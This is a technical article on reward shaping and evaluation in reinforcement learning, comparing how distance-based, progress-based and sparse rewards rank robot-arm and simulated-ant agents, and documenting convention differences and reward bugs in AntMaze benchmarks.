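where d is the object's distance from the target before the action and d′ its distance afterwards. They tried 0 and 1 for λ, and 1 and 2 for p. With λ = 0, the reward is a penalty for distance on every step, the kind that favoured the ant at the wall. With λ = 1, it pays for progress and charges for retreat, so circling earns nothing.

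With or without relabelling, the algorithm learned none of the three tasks from any of these rewards, including the squared distance penalty (λ = 0, p = 2), which did best. Rescaling the distances, capping the large ones and adding a term that rewarded moving the gripper towards the object did not help either.

Their first explanation was the gap between the reward and the condition for success. The progress version shows how wide it is. With λ = 1 and p = 1, the rewards of an episode add up to

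(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

which is the initial distance minus the final one. Take a box that starts 30 centimetres away. If the arm leaves it 7 centimetres from the target, at the edge of success, the return is 23. If the arm leaves it 8 centimetres away, the episode is a failure and the return is 22. An arm that stops at 8 centimetres every time averages 22 and never succeeds, while an arm that puts the box exactly on the target in half its episodes and ignores it in the other half averages 15 and succeeds half the time. Squaring the distances makes the edge of success even harder to see in the return, since the two boxes then earn 851 and 836, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

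That sum is what a log would show, but the arm learned from a discounted one. Andrychowicz and colleagues set γ to 0.98 and applied it at the last step of an episode as at any other, so the learner valued each episode as if it would continue. Let D stand for the discounted sum of all the distances to come, each raised to the power p. The distance penalty then has a value of −D. For the progress reward, the value works out as

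d₀^p − (1 − γ)D = d₀^p − 0.02D

For the learner, the progress reward was equivalent to the distance penalty divided by fifty, with a constant added. Both rank every pair of policies identically from a given start, so the fact that both failed is weaker evidence than two independent failures would be.

A potential-based reward would have multiplied d′^p by γ, giving every policy the same value, d₀^p. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward preserves the ranking of policies under the task's own reward, but these experiments had no separate task reward.

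I think the gap between reward and success cannot explain the whole failure. A policy that reliably put the box on the target and kept it there would do well on all of these rewards and meet the success condition, but the arms never came close to learning one. The second explanation accounts for this better. Shaped rewards penalise clumsy behaviour, such as moving the box the wrong way, which can discourage exploration. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw some arms learn not to touch the box at all.

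If an unskilled arm knocks the box a distance x in a random direction, the expected squared distance from the target rises by x². For a box that starts 30 centimetres away, a 10-centimetre knock raises it from 900 to 1,000 square centimetres. Under a reward that penalises squared distance, an arm that cannot yet steer the box therefore does best, on average, to leave it where it is. The sparse reward does not penalise a clumsy knock, because the box was already outside the success radius, and relabelling turns the knock into a useful example of how to move a box to some other place.

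Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded only that simple shaping without knowledge of the particular task does not work well. Other groups had already trained arms on shaped rewards, but with more elaborate formulas. One reward for stacking two bricks had five terms that needed careful weighting.

### Shaped rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since trained arms successfully with plain distance rewards, at least on easier tasks. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models of robot arm to reach for everyday objects seen through a camera. In the main simulated comparison, the reward on every step was minus the distance from gripper to object, with a bonus of 5 once the gripper came within 10 centimetres. They report success rates of 99 per cent in reaching, both for training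 objects and for new ones.

Reaching is easier than pushing because the arm only has to control its own gripper. The reward also matches success better than the 2017 rewards did, because the arm gets a bonus when it enters the goal region and the episode ends there, which stops the penalties. Shahriar and colleagues still warn that distance rewards often create local optima that keep an agent from the best behaviour.

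They also tested a reward that doesn't require measuring distance. It rises from 0 towards 1 as the target fills more of the camera image. Unlike the distance penalty, this reward is positive on every step, so an arm can collect more by delaying success if success ends the episode. By their formula, an arm earns 0.46 a step when the target fills a tenth of the image. If the bonus for arrival were still 5, hovering just out of range for 11 steps at that rate would earn as much as the bonus, and the arm could still finish afterwards. They nevertheless found the image-based reward effective for training.

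Other recent work uses a model to estimate the arm's progress and adds the estimate to a sparse reward for success. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score progress between 0 and 1. Its 27,000 training episodes included staged collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects, with scores that fall after the mishap. During reinforcement learning, the arm received a score after every five actions. Fang and colleagues scaled these scores to total at most 1 over an episode, which is also the reward for success. A failed episode therefore can't have a higher undiscounted return than a successful one.

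The arm's success rate, measured over 500 trials for each saved version of the agent, was competitive with or better than the rate from training on the sparse reward alone. The gain was modest, but the arms of 2017 had failed completely. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this arm began with a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, while the 2017 arms had to discover how to move a box.

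Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, found larger gains. They train a classifier to tell the steps of past successful episodes from those of failed ones. The agent then receives 1 for success plus, on each step, a limited bonus or penalty according to which kind of episode the step resembles:

r = r_success + λ · clip(log(w⁺/w⁻))

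Here w⁺ is the estimated frequency of that state and action at that point in past successful episodes, and w⁻ is the corresponding estimate for past failed episodes. The clip keeps the logarithm within fixed bounds.

Although this formula is not a difference of potentials, Tsao and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises it also maximises the success rate, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Under that condition, an agent that once succeeded after taking an action in some state can do so again, so a bonus for returning there does not lead it away from success. In their experiments, the method roughly halved the training needed to fine-tune a large pretrained robot policy, and in many cases agents learned tasks that they had failed to learn from the sparse reward alone. The proof covers only the best policies, so an imperfect agent with a higher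 shaped return than another may still succeed less often. Success rate is therefore still the measure to use when comparing such agents.

Researchers have also returned to potential-based shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes how to get the potential from a vision-language model and keep improving it during training. Since the theorem holds for any potential, the model's mistakes cannot change which policy is best, as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Language models can also write the whole reward function, but the theorem does not cover that case, so mistakes can change which policy is best.

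### How far progress can outweigh success

Adding progress to a reward for success is safer than replacing success with progress, and one can calculate how much safer. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, did so for language models that carry out long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a retailer's database from damaged files. A strict checker passes or fails the files that the agent submits. A separate program scores the files after every turn against a hidden correct answer. This score, Φ, rises from 0 to 1 as the agent completes the stages of the work, and it falls if the agent spoils something it had finished. Each turn earns λ times the change in Φ. The changes telescope, so the return of an attempt is

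R = S + λΦ(s_T)

where S is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.25.

This is potential-based shaping without the repair that Grześ proposed, which sets the final potential to zero. The final potential was deliberately kept because the training method compares several attempts at the same task and learns only from differences in their rewards. If an agent passes 5 per cent of the time and the reward is sparse, all eight attempts fail in 66 per cent of groups, and those groups contribute nothing to training. In a trial with 24 groups on the database task, none of the 192 attempts earned the reward for passing, but the final potential varied within every group. Setting it to zero would have given all the attempts in a group the same total reward.

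In an ablation, a small model trained on progress and success had an average graded score of 0.29 on 18 test tasks with five attempts each, compared with 0.25 for a model trained on success alone. It fully solved the task in 7 per cent of attempts, compared with 6 per cent, and solved 11 per cent of tasks at least once, compared with 6 per cent. These differences in success amount to roughly one more attempt out of 90 and one more task out of 18, so the evidence that shaping improved partial work is stronger than the evidence that it produced more finished work.

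Another variant rewarded the agent on every turn for the value of Φ instead of the change in Φ. More attempts then reached their text limit before submitting anything. Under this scheme, an agent receives reward again on each turn it stays in a good state, as an ant does under the distance reward when it waits near its target.

The price of keeping the final potential is that a less successful policy can have a higher expected return. Let policy 1 pass with probability p₁ and policy 2 with a higher probability p₂. A pass earns 1 + λ, because Φ is 1 whenever the checker accepts the files. Write Φ̄₁ and Φ̄₂ for the average final progress in each policy's failures. The expected returns are

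J₁ = p₁(1 + λ) + (1 − p₁)λΦ̄₁

J₂ = p₂(1 + λ) + (1 − p₂)λΦ̄₂

and the less successful policy leads by

J₁ − J₂ = −(p₂ − p₁)(1 + λ) + λ[(1 − p₁)Φ̄₁ − (1 − p₂)Φ̄₂]

The bracket is largest when policy 1 always fails at the very end of the work and policy 2 always fails with nothing done, so that Φ̄₁ = 1 and Φ̄₂ = 0. Even then the lead is only

λ(1 − p₁) − (p₂ − p₁)(1 + λ)

which is positive only if

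p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.25 the right-hand side is 0.2(1 − p₁). The largest possible reversal therefore shrinks as the less successful policy improves:

| Success rate of the less successful policy | It can have the higher return only if the other's success rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 92% |

These are limits, and expected return will misrank ordinary pairs of agents only over smaller gaps in success rate. Suppose policy 1 passes half the time and averages 0.9 progress in its failures, while policy 2 averages only 0.2. If policy 2 passes 55 per cent of the time, its expected return is 0.71, below policy 1's 0.74. If it passes 60 per cent of the time, its return rises to 0.77 and the ranking is correct. An agent can still fail with full progress, though. In one attempt the agent rebuilt the whole database but never submitted it,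 so it had Φ = 1 and received no reward for passing.

The bound tightens as λ falls. A reversal can span at most 50 percentage points at λ = 1 and at most 4.8 at λ = 0.05. As λ grows without limit, the condition approaches p₂ < 1, which excludes almost nothing. The 2017 arms trained on progress were roughly at this limit, since they received no separate reward for success.

Even with a small λ, training rewards only progress in groups where every attempt fails. The rewards in such a group differ only in the progress term, which is multiplied by λ. The training method divides these differences by their spread, so λ cancels.

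## Ants that come close to the goal and do not arrive

*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) includes ant mazes in which the reward depends on distance along the shortest walkable route, so an ant gains nothing by pressing against a wall that hides the target. Even with this reward, one agent often earned a reasonable return although it never reached the target in any evaluation.

### A reward that goes round the walls

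DMC-VB is a collection of recordings from which agents learn to control simulated bodies using camera images. It has seven maze layouts: one empty, three with a single obstacle and three with several. At the start of each episode, the simulator puts the ant and the target, a green sphere, in random places. The reward on every step is

r = −d/d_max

where d is the length of the shortest route from the ant to the target, and d_max is the length of that route from the farthest point in the maze. The reward therefore lies between −1 and 0. The episode ends when the ant touches the target. There is no bonus for arriving, but the penalties stop.

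Ortiz and colleagues trained one agent per layout on this reward and recorded it at two levels of skill. They defined the levels by reward: the "expert" is the first saved version to achieve 95 per cent of the final reward, and the "medium" version achieves 50 per cent. The recorded episodes had these returns:

| Mazes | Recordings | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
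| Empty | expert | −26.6 | 20.4 | −160.9 | −22.8 | −0.9 |
| Empty | medium | −172.2 | 138.7 | −937.3 | −131.5 | −2.1 |
| Single obstacle | expert | −65.5 | 63.6 | −603.4 | −46.1 | −0.7 |
| Single obstacle | medium | −131.1 | 185.5 | −1,156.9 | −61.0 | −0.7 |
| Several obstacles | expert | −76.6 | 68.2 | −512.1 | −60.7 | −0.9 |
| Several obstacles | medium | −176.0 | 181.2 | −1,036.7 | −118.7 | −0.8 |

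In the single-obstacle mazes, expert episodes had returns from −0.7 to −603 and overlapped a great deal with medium episodes. A quarter of the medium episodes had a return of about −20 or better, while half of the expert episodes were below −46.

### Why the starting distance matters so much

Much of this spread probably comes from where the ant and the target happened to start. Suppose an ant walks the shortest route at a constant speed and would need 300 steps to cover a distance of d_max. If it starts at a fraction D of that distance, it arrives after 300D steps, and its average penalty on the way is D/2. Its return is

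−300D × D/2 = −150D²

The loss grows with the square of the starting distance, because a longer walk has more steps and a higher average penalty per step. An ant that starts at a tenth of d_max gets −1.5, and one that starts at the farthest point gets −150, though both walk equally well. This difference is close to the full range of the expert recordings in the empty maze.

The target's position also affects the reward, because d_max depends on it. In an empty square maze, the farthest point from a target in the centre is half as far away as the farthest point from a target in a corner. A walk of the same length and speed therefore loses twice as much reward when the target is in the centre.

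A failure can easily have a higher return than a success under these conditions. Ortiz and colleagues do not state a time limit for the mazes, but no step costs more than 1, so the worst recorded return of −1,156.9 requires at least 1,157 steps. Assume a limit of 1,200, and take two episodes:

- The first ant starts at 0.05 of d_max from its target and never moves. It loses 0.05 on each of 1,200 steps, so its return is −60.
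- The second ant starts at 0.8 of d_max and walks straight to its target in 240 steps. Its return is −96.

The returns look different when compared with what was possible from each starting position. A competent walker would have got −0.4 from the first ant's start, while an ant that stood still at the second ant's start would have got −960.

For this reason Ortiz and colleagues report two more measures for the mazes: the fraction of evaluation episodes in which the ant reaches the target, and its average velocity towards the target, which they set to zero when the ant fails. They describe both as independent of the initial distance, unlike the reward. This is a little too strong for the success fraction, because an ant with a poor gait may reach only the targets that start nearby, but it is much less sensitive than the reward to any one start. In an evaluation of 30 episodes, a single episode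 can change the success rate by at most 3.3 percentage points, whereas an episode with a return of −603 lowers the average return by 20.

### The agent that never arrived

The agent with no successes, LFD + BC, learned in two stages. First, an encoder network learned to compress camera images into 64 numbers by training on latent forward dynamics (LFD), which means predicting the compressed version of the next image from the current one and the ant's action. Ortiz and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its output by behavioural cloning (BC), which trains the policy to copy the recorded actions.

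They compared it with three other agents that cloned the same recordings from images. One learned its encoder along with its policy, without pretraining. The other two pretrained their encoders, one to predict which action led from one image to the next and the other to reconstruct the image. In the mazes, the agent without pretraining had the highest return and the highest success rate. Ortiz and colleagues describe the results on the two measures as similar overall, except for LFD + BC, which often had reasonable returns but a success rate of zero.

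The agent never reached the goal in any of the six combinations of maze type and recording quality. Each published figure is based on 30 episodes, so it failed at least 180 times. If its chance of success was about the same in all six combinations, that chance was very probably below 2 per cent.

Random starts cannot fully explain the reasonable returns, because the other agents also had random starts. In an empty square maze, the average starting distance is about half of d_max, so an ant that stood still for 1,200 steps would average roughly −580, far below even the medium recordings. To do much better without arriving, an ant has to spend most of its time close to the target.

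An ant might start at half of d_max, walk towards the target at the speed assumed above, and then hover at 0.05 of d_max until time runs out. It would lose 37 on the way and 53 while hovering, for a return of −90. This is better than the average medium recording in all three types of maze, although the ant never reaches the target. An ant that took the same route and touched the target would get −37.5. If the first ant hovered at 0.01 of d_max instead, its return would be −48, so hovering closer to the target raises the return even though the ant still fails.

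Giving every agent the same starts would not remove this problem. As in the U-shaped maze, an ant that arrives late can have a lower return than one that stops short of the target. Starting from half of d_max, an ant that walks at a steady pace and arrives later than about step 362 has a lower return than the one that hovers at 0.05, even though this maze has no false optimum.

Chance may also have raised the published scores, because Ortiz and colleagues evaluated each agent 20 times during training and reported the best score in their main comparison. If an agent's returns vary as much as those in the medium recordings from the single-obstacle mazes, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of 34. The best of 20 independent averages would then be about 60 points above the agent's true average, mostly because that evaluation drew easy starts. Easy starts can't explain a success rate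 of zero, since they make the targets easier to reach.

We do not know which of these explanations applies, because the paper does not describe where the LFD + BC ants went. Hovering near the target would fit a weakness of the LFD encoder, though. In the benchmark's walking tasks, Ortiz and colleagues tested how well a second network could recover the body's true state from each encoder's output, and the LFD encoder did worst. If its output was similarly imprecise in the mazes, the policy might have had enough information to move the ant toward the target but not to place its legs to touch it.

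In the walking tasks, the reward made the weak agent easy to identify. With expert recordings and a plain background, LFD + BC scored 59 on a two-legged walker, compared with 948 for the agent without pretraining. The walker earns its reward by reaching a target speed, so an agent that cannot walk gets almost nothing. In the maze, an ant that cannot reach the goal still gets a return that depends on where it spends its time.

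Unlike the ants and robot arms discussed so far, LFD + BC never learned from the reward. It copied recorded actions, and the reward was used only to score it. Its reasonable returns therefore cannot come from exploiting a loophole during training. A distance reward can misjudge even an agent that was not trained to maximise it, because of how the reward scores failures.

Return and success agreed in another of the paper's experiments. Ortiz and colleagues hid the green sphere and gave each agent ten expert recordings of walks from one fixed start to one fixed target. They compared three ways of training the encoder, and the same one gave the best return, success fraction and velocity. Fixing the start and target removes the variation in starting distance, so we would expect this agreement if that variation causes much of the disagreement between return and success. The support is weak, however,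 because the comparison did not include LFD + BC.

### High predicted reward throughout the goal room

In DMC-VB, the environment gives a nearly full reward to an ant close to its target. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) describes an ant that also wandered near its target without arriving, but there the high reward was only a prediction by the agent's own model.

They study zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on recordings without rewards and then has to carry out a new task without further training. It learns what the task is from a set of states labelled with their rewards. The existing agent they set out to improve, TD-JEPA, has an encoder that turns a state s into a list of 50 numbers, ψ(s). It then looks for 50 weights, z, such that

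V(s) = ψ(s) · z

comes as close as possible to the labelled rewards. After rescaling, the weights also tell the policy which behaviour to use.

V(s) is thus the model's estimate of the reward for being in state s. Nakshbandi and colleagues sometimes call it a value estimate, but they define it as an estimate of the immediate reward only. The return includes only the rewards that the environment gives, not V(s).

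The estimate can be poor because the labels contain little information. Nakshbandi and colleagues note that in tasks with a sparse reward, fewer than 1 per cent of transitions have a nonzero reward. Their main experiments use 10,000 labelled transitions, which leaves fewer than 100 useful examples for fitting 50 weights. Some of the 50 numbers are irrelevant to the task, but the fit still gives them weights because of chance correlations. According to Nakshbandi and colleagues, this spreads the predicted reward over a wide area and leaves little contrast between the target and its surroundings.

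One episode in the large maze from OGBench illustrates the result. On a map of the maze, TD-JEPA's predicted reward is high across most of the room that contains the target, with no sharp peak at the target. The ant moves in and out of this room, doubles back near the target and runs out of time. Along its path, the predicted reward fluctuates without rising overall and at one point drops almost to zero. The predictions on the map and along the path may differ because they depend on the ant's whole state. Only two of the state's 29 numbers give the ant's position on the floor, and the rest describe its height, posture and movement.

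When an ant comes close to the goal but does not arrive, the episode counts as a failure and its sparse rewards add up to zero, so the environment's own measures are not misleading. Adding up the predicted rewards instead could rank an ant that wandered around the room for hundreds of steps above one that walked straight to the target.

Nakshbandi and colleagues tried to sharpen the predictions by adding a training penalty that pushes the encoder to use fewer of its 50 numbers for each state. With this change, the average success rate on the same kind of task rose from 40.6 to 55.6 per cent, and the predicted reward formed a clearer peak at the target. In the matching episode, the ant reached the target, and the new agent's predicted reward rose steadily as the ant approached.

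The improvement in success is well supported, with ten training runs per method, but the explanation for it is less certain. Nakshbandi and colleagues use the episode as an illustration, and their evidence for the explanation is how closely V(s) follows the ant's distance from the target. The new encoder did better on this test in most tasks. In one of the large-maze tasks, the difference was not statistically significant, even though the success rate rose from 57.2 to 70.6 per cent.

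The test also measures linearity rather than accuracy, because it fits a line between the predicted reward and the straight-line distance to the target. A perfect prediction of the sparse reward would fit such a line badly, since it would be zero everywhere except right beside the target. A good score means that the prediction changes gradually with distance, which may help an ant find its way but does not make the prediction a better estimate of the environment's reward.

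## Sparse-reward AntMaze: when return equals success and when it does not

With a sparse reward, the ant earns nothing for waiting at a wall or wandering around the room that contains its target. Its return still need not equal its success rate, because the 0-or-1 reward is given at each step, so the return also depends on what happens after the ant arrives. The episode may end, the ant may keep collecting 1 on every step, or the target may move.

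### How D4RL scores the ant

In D4RL's AntMaze, the ant receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, and the episode ends there. The highest possible return is therefore 1, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the average return equals the success rate. Checking for success at any step gives the same result as checking only at the last step, because the first step inside the goal circle is also the last step of the episode.

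Fu and colleagues convert each agent's average return J into a normalised score:

score = 100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random)

J_random is the average return of uniformly random actions over 100 episodes. J_expert is the return of a skilled agent in some of the benchmark's tasks, but for AntMaze it is an estimate of the highest possible score. With reference values of 0 and 1, the formula reduces to 100 × J, the percentage of successes. The published results fit these values. Conservative Q-learning, the best method on the medium and large mazes at the time, had a raw return of 0.5 and a score of 53.7 on one set of medium-maze recordings. On one large-maze set, it had a raw return of 0.2 and a score of 15.8.

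The same formula does not give a percentage of successes in Maze2D, a simpler task in the benchmark where a ball replaces the ant. Raw returns exceed 100, so the ball evidently collects reward on many steps of an episode. In the smallest maze, the published pairs of raw and normalised scores imply reference returns of about 24 for random actions and 162 for the expert. A score of 62.7 in that maze corresponds to a return of 110, and one method scored −16, although a success rate cannot be negative.

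Researchers still use D4RL's AntMaze. *Variance-Averse $n$-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) calls it a canonical benchmark for sparse rewards and long planning horizons. A reader can treat an AntMaze score as a percentage of successes if the experiment kept the original reward and rule for ending an episode.

### One walk, five returns

Suppose an ant first enters the goal circle at step 300 of an episode that can last 1,000 steps. The table shows its undiscounted return under five conventions.

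| Convention | Return | Return if the ant never arrives | What the return measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, and the episode ends | 1 | 0 | whether the ant arrived |
| −1 on every step before arrival, 0 on arrival, and the episode ends | −299 | −1,000 | how soon the ant arrived |
| 1 on every step in the circle, with a fixed target where the ant stays | 701 | 0 | how long the ant was at the target |
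| 1 on each arrival, after which a new target appears | 3 | 0 | how many targets the ant reached |
| 1 on every step in the circle, with a fixed target that the ant leaves after 20 steps | 20 | 0 | how long the ant was at the target, even if it ended elsewhere |

The return is 3 if the ant takes another 300 steps to reach each new target, arriving at steps 300, 600 and 900.

When the ant can stay on a fixed target and keep collecting reward, a fast agent can have a higher average return than a more reliable one, even if the reward is as sparse as D4RL's. Suppose a slow agent reaches the target in 90 per cent of its episodes, always at step 800, and stays there. Its return is 201 in each successful episode and 181 on average. A fast agent that arrives at step 300 and stays, but succeeds in only 40 per cent of its episodes, has an average return of 280.

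A reward of −1 for every step before arrival produces the same ranking, with average returns of −819 for the slow agent and −720 for the fast one. An ant that arrives at step τ and stays receives 1,001 − τ on the fixed target and −(τ − 1) with the step penalty. An ant that never arrives receives 0 and −1,000. The two returns therefore always differ by exactly 1,000, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Under either convention, any successful episode has a higher return than any failed one, so return and success can disagree only in averages over several episodes.

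If the evaluator checks for success at the last step, an ant that reaches the goal and then drifts away can fail with a higher return than an ant that succeeds. For example, an ant that arrives at step 300 and leaves after 20 steps fails with a return of 20, while one that arrives at step 990 and stays succeeds with a return of 11.

When a new target appears after each arrival, an agent that reaches one target in every episode averages a return of 1. An agent that reaches three targets in 40 per cent of its episodes and none in the rest averages 1.2, although it fails in most episodes. A similar task in another simulation library, *go to target*, has one setting for whether the target moves after the walker reaches it and another for how many steps pass before it moves. If the walker earns reward on each of those steps, its return depends on this delay as well as on the number of targets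 it reaches.

D4RL's convention avoids all these problems, but only for the undiscounted return. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always reaches the goal at step 300 has a discounted return of 0.05, while one that reaches it at step 100 in a fifth of its episodes and fails in the rest has a discounted return of 0.07. The learner's value estimate is therefore not a success rate, even when the evaluation score is.

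### Why learners subtract 1 from the reward

Several offline methods subtract 1 from every AntMaze reward during training. The ant then receives −1 on each step before arrival and 0 when it arrives, but researchers still report the success rate from the original reward. Ni and colleagues subtract 1 in this way, and the GitHub user perrin-isir, in *Has Offline RL success on antmaze been reproduced with Minari's antmaze datasets?*, points to the same subtraction in the published code of implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm.

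Subtracting a constant from every reward looks harmless, but the table shows that it turns a measure of success into a measure of speed. An ant that arrives sooner has a shorter episode, so it pays the charge fewer times. For the discounted return that the learner maximises, however, the subtraction does not change the ranking at all. Suppose k steps pass before the step on which the ant arrives. Under the original reward, the value of its starting state is

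V = γ^k

After the subtraction, the value is

V′ = −(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) = −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) = (V − 1)/(1 − γ)

An ant that never arrives has V = 0 and V′ = −1/(1 − γ), which fits the same formula. Because the relation is linear, it also holds for averages over many possible episodes. With γ = 0.99 it becomes

V′ = 100V − 100

so every policy keeps its place in the ranking.

The modified reward probably helps by making the values easier for a neural network to learn. At 300 steps from the target, moving one step closer raises V by only about 0.0005, which small errors in the network can hide, but raises V′ by about 0.05. IQL trains its policy to copy recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with each action's advantage, which is how much better than usual the action is estimated to be in that state. If the algorithm multiplies advantages by 10 before taking the exponential,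 an advantage of 0.0005 raises an action's weight by half a per cent, while one of 0.05 raises it by 65 per cent. With the original reward, the policy would therefore copy good and bad steps almost equally in most of the maze.

Multiplying the reward by 100 would have the same effect on scale. Moving the values down by 100 may help in another way. Under the original reward, most states in the maze have values near 0, so an untrained network that outputs numbers near 0 is already almost accurate for them. Under the shifted reward, the same outputs are far too high, so nearly every recorded step produces a training error.

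The shift makes it more harmful to mistakenly program the learner to treat the time limit as termination instead of truncation, which counts everything after step 1,000 as 0. That is nearly correct for an ant stuck in a dead end under the original reward, but under the shifted reward 0 is the value of having reached the goal. The learner then gives the dead end a value of −1 on the last step, when its true value is close to −100, and may steer towards it.

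Researchers evaluate with the original reward so that the return keeps its meaning. If someone mistakenly put the shifted return of −299 into D4RL's formula, a successful episode would score −29,900.

### What the end of an episode gives away

Ending the episode on arrival makes the score easy to interpret, but it can also give some learners extra information. Ni and colleagues study agents that learn a model of the environment from recordings and then practise inside it. Their agent learns the reward and the physics from the recordings, but they assume it already knows the termination function, the rule that determines whether a step ends the episode. In many tasks this function reveals little, such as which postures count as a fall. In AntMaze, an episode terminates exactly when the ant earns its reward, so the function also tells the agent the reward for every state, including states that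 no recording visits.

This information could matter a good deal because the agent of Ni and colleagues routinely imagines 64 to 512 steps ahead. If it had to learn where the reward is, its model might predict a reward in the wrong corridor, and the agent would then practise walking there. An agent that can apply the real termination rule to each imagined position avoids this mistake, although it can still be wrong about how its legs will move. Ni and colleagues point out the leak and restrict their AntMaze comparisons because of it. Success rate still correctly measures how often each agent arrives, but if only one of two agents had access to the goal's location, it would be unfair to credit the whole difference between them to their learning algorithms.

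### The options in Gymnasium-Robotics

The current public version of AntMaze is part of Gymnasium-Robotics, a library of simulated robot tasks, and supports most of the conventions in the table. If the option continuing_task is False, the episode ends when the ant comes within half a metre of the target, as in D4RL. If it is True, the episode runs until the time limit, and the reset_target option determines whether the target moves after the ant reaches it.

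The official descriptions of reset_target contradict each other. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2023), True moves the target, and False leaves it in place, so that reward accumulates while the ant stays nearby. The environment's documentation gives the opposite meanings. The Farama Foundation's AntMaze recordings support the release notes. Their settings list reset_target as False, and according to their description, the target does not move and reward accumulates. A user who relies on the documentation could therefore expect a count of targets but get a count of steps, which for the ant in the table means 701 instead of 3.

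The circle's radius is not entirely clear either. The documentation gives 0.5 metres for both reward and termination, but its version history mentions a goal radius of 0.45 metres. An ant that stops 0.47 metres from the target would succeed only with the larger radius.

The dense variant has a more serious ambiguity. The ant's documentation defines its reward as −d, where d is the distance to the target. The Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, which describes the version with a ball, gives e^(−d), and the Foundation's *Releases* record a correction to the ball's reward description in version 1.3.2 of the library. According to the documentation, the two environments have the same tasks, so the ant's reward formula is worth checking in the code.

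If the episode ends on arrival, the choice of reward formula can reverse the ranking of two ants. Suppose both start 12 metres from the target, with no walls in the way, and walk at the same speed. One arrives at step 300, while the other stops 0.6 metres short, just outside the circle, and waits. If the reward is minus the distance, the ant that arrives has the higher return, about −1,900 compared with −2,300. If the reward is e^(−d), every step adds a positive amount until the episode ends, so the ant that arrives gets only about 16 while the ant that waits gets about 400.

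### How the sparse reward came to be always zero

Versions 1 and 2 of the environment belong to D4RL. Version 3 is a rewrite that the Farama Foundation released in January 2023, with a warning that its configuration was not identical to the original. Version 4, released on 18 September 2023, fixed a bug in the sparse reward. The fix is described in the documentation's version history only as the reward no longer always being zero, but according to the release notes, the bug affected only environments with continuing_task set to True. In those environments, the ant received 0 on every step, even when it reached the target.

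The cause was the order of two operations. In the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, the interface that these mazes use, the environment works out reward and termination from the achieved goal, which here is the ant's position, and the desired goal, which is the target's position. The version history says that version 4 split the old termination check into one function that only checks and another that moves the target. The old check therefore seems to have done both jobs. A step on which the ant arrived would have gone like this:

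1. The simulator moves the ant to a point 0.3 metres from the target.
2. The termination check finds that the ant has arrived. Because the task continues, it puts the target in a new place, say 12 metres away.
3. The reward function measures the distance from the ant to the new target, gets 12 metres, and returns 0.

On all other steps, the ant was outside the circle and the reward was 0 anyway. Version 4 computes the reward before it moves the target.

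With this bug, a perfect agent and one that never moves both have a return of zero. A researcher who used return to count successes would have reported a success rate of zero for every algorithm, and might have concluded that the maze was too hard. These zeros would have looked just like the genuine ones that Duan and colleagues reported in 2016.

Version 4 also fixed a bug that could start an episode with the ant already at its target. The ant then succeeded without walking, so this bug could raise the success rate, while the reward bug kept the return at zero.

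The release notes for version 4 also list a success flag, which the environment returns at every step, separately from the reward. The May 2023 notes had already announced one for all the maze environments. The flag lets an evaluator count arrivals without inferring them from the return, but the evaluator still has to decide at which steps to check it. For example, in OGBench's ant mazes, *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) counts an episode as a success if the ant reaches the goal at any time before the limit.

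Version 5, the current one, lets users load other robots into the maze. In this version, the ant can sometimes pass through walls, according to the GitHub user abagaria in *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*.

### The Minari recordings

The choice of convention also affects the newer AntMaze datasets in Minari, a library of offline reinforcement learning datasets that the Farama Foundation introduced in *Announcing Minari* (2023). To create them, the foundation trained an ant to walk to nearby points and then had it follow a planner's waypoints to the target, much as Fu and colleagues had done for D4RL. Unlike in D4RL, the episode continues after the ant arrives and the target stays in place, so the ant receives a reward of 1 for every step it remains there.

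Each dataset comes with a lower and an upper reference return for the normalisation formula. The lower is 0, as in D4RL, but the upper is far above 1: 305 and 312 for two medium-maze datasets, 354 and 382 for two large-maze datasets, and 465 for one from the U-shaped maze. A normalised score therefore compares the time an agent spends at the target with a reference time. On the medium-maze dataset with a reference of 312, an agent that always arrives at step 800 and stays would score 64. An agent that arrives at step 300 and stays in half its episodes, and never arrives in the rest, would score 112. Under D4RL's convention, these agents would score 100 and 50.

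The user Perrin-isir reports that IQL does much worse on Minari's medium and large AntMaze datasets than it typically does on D4RL's, even with the same settings and the same subtraction of 1 from the rewards. The results on these Minari mazes were above zero, and the ant sometimes walked to easy targets. Offline learning worked on Minari's simplest maze, which is U-shaped.

Perrin-isir suspected that the recordings contained too little walking. The Farama Foundation's *medium play v1* contains 1,000,000 steps in 1,000 episodes, but in many episodes the ant reaches the target after 200 or 300 steps and stands on it for the rest of the episode. Perrin-isir estimated that about 250,000 steps were useful, and regenerated the medium-maze data, ending each episode after the ant succeeded. IQL did no better. Downgrading the physics simulator did not help either.

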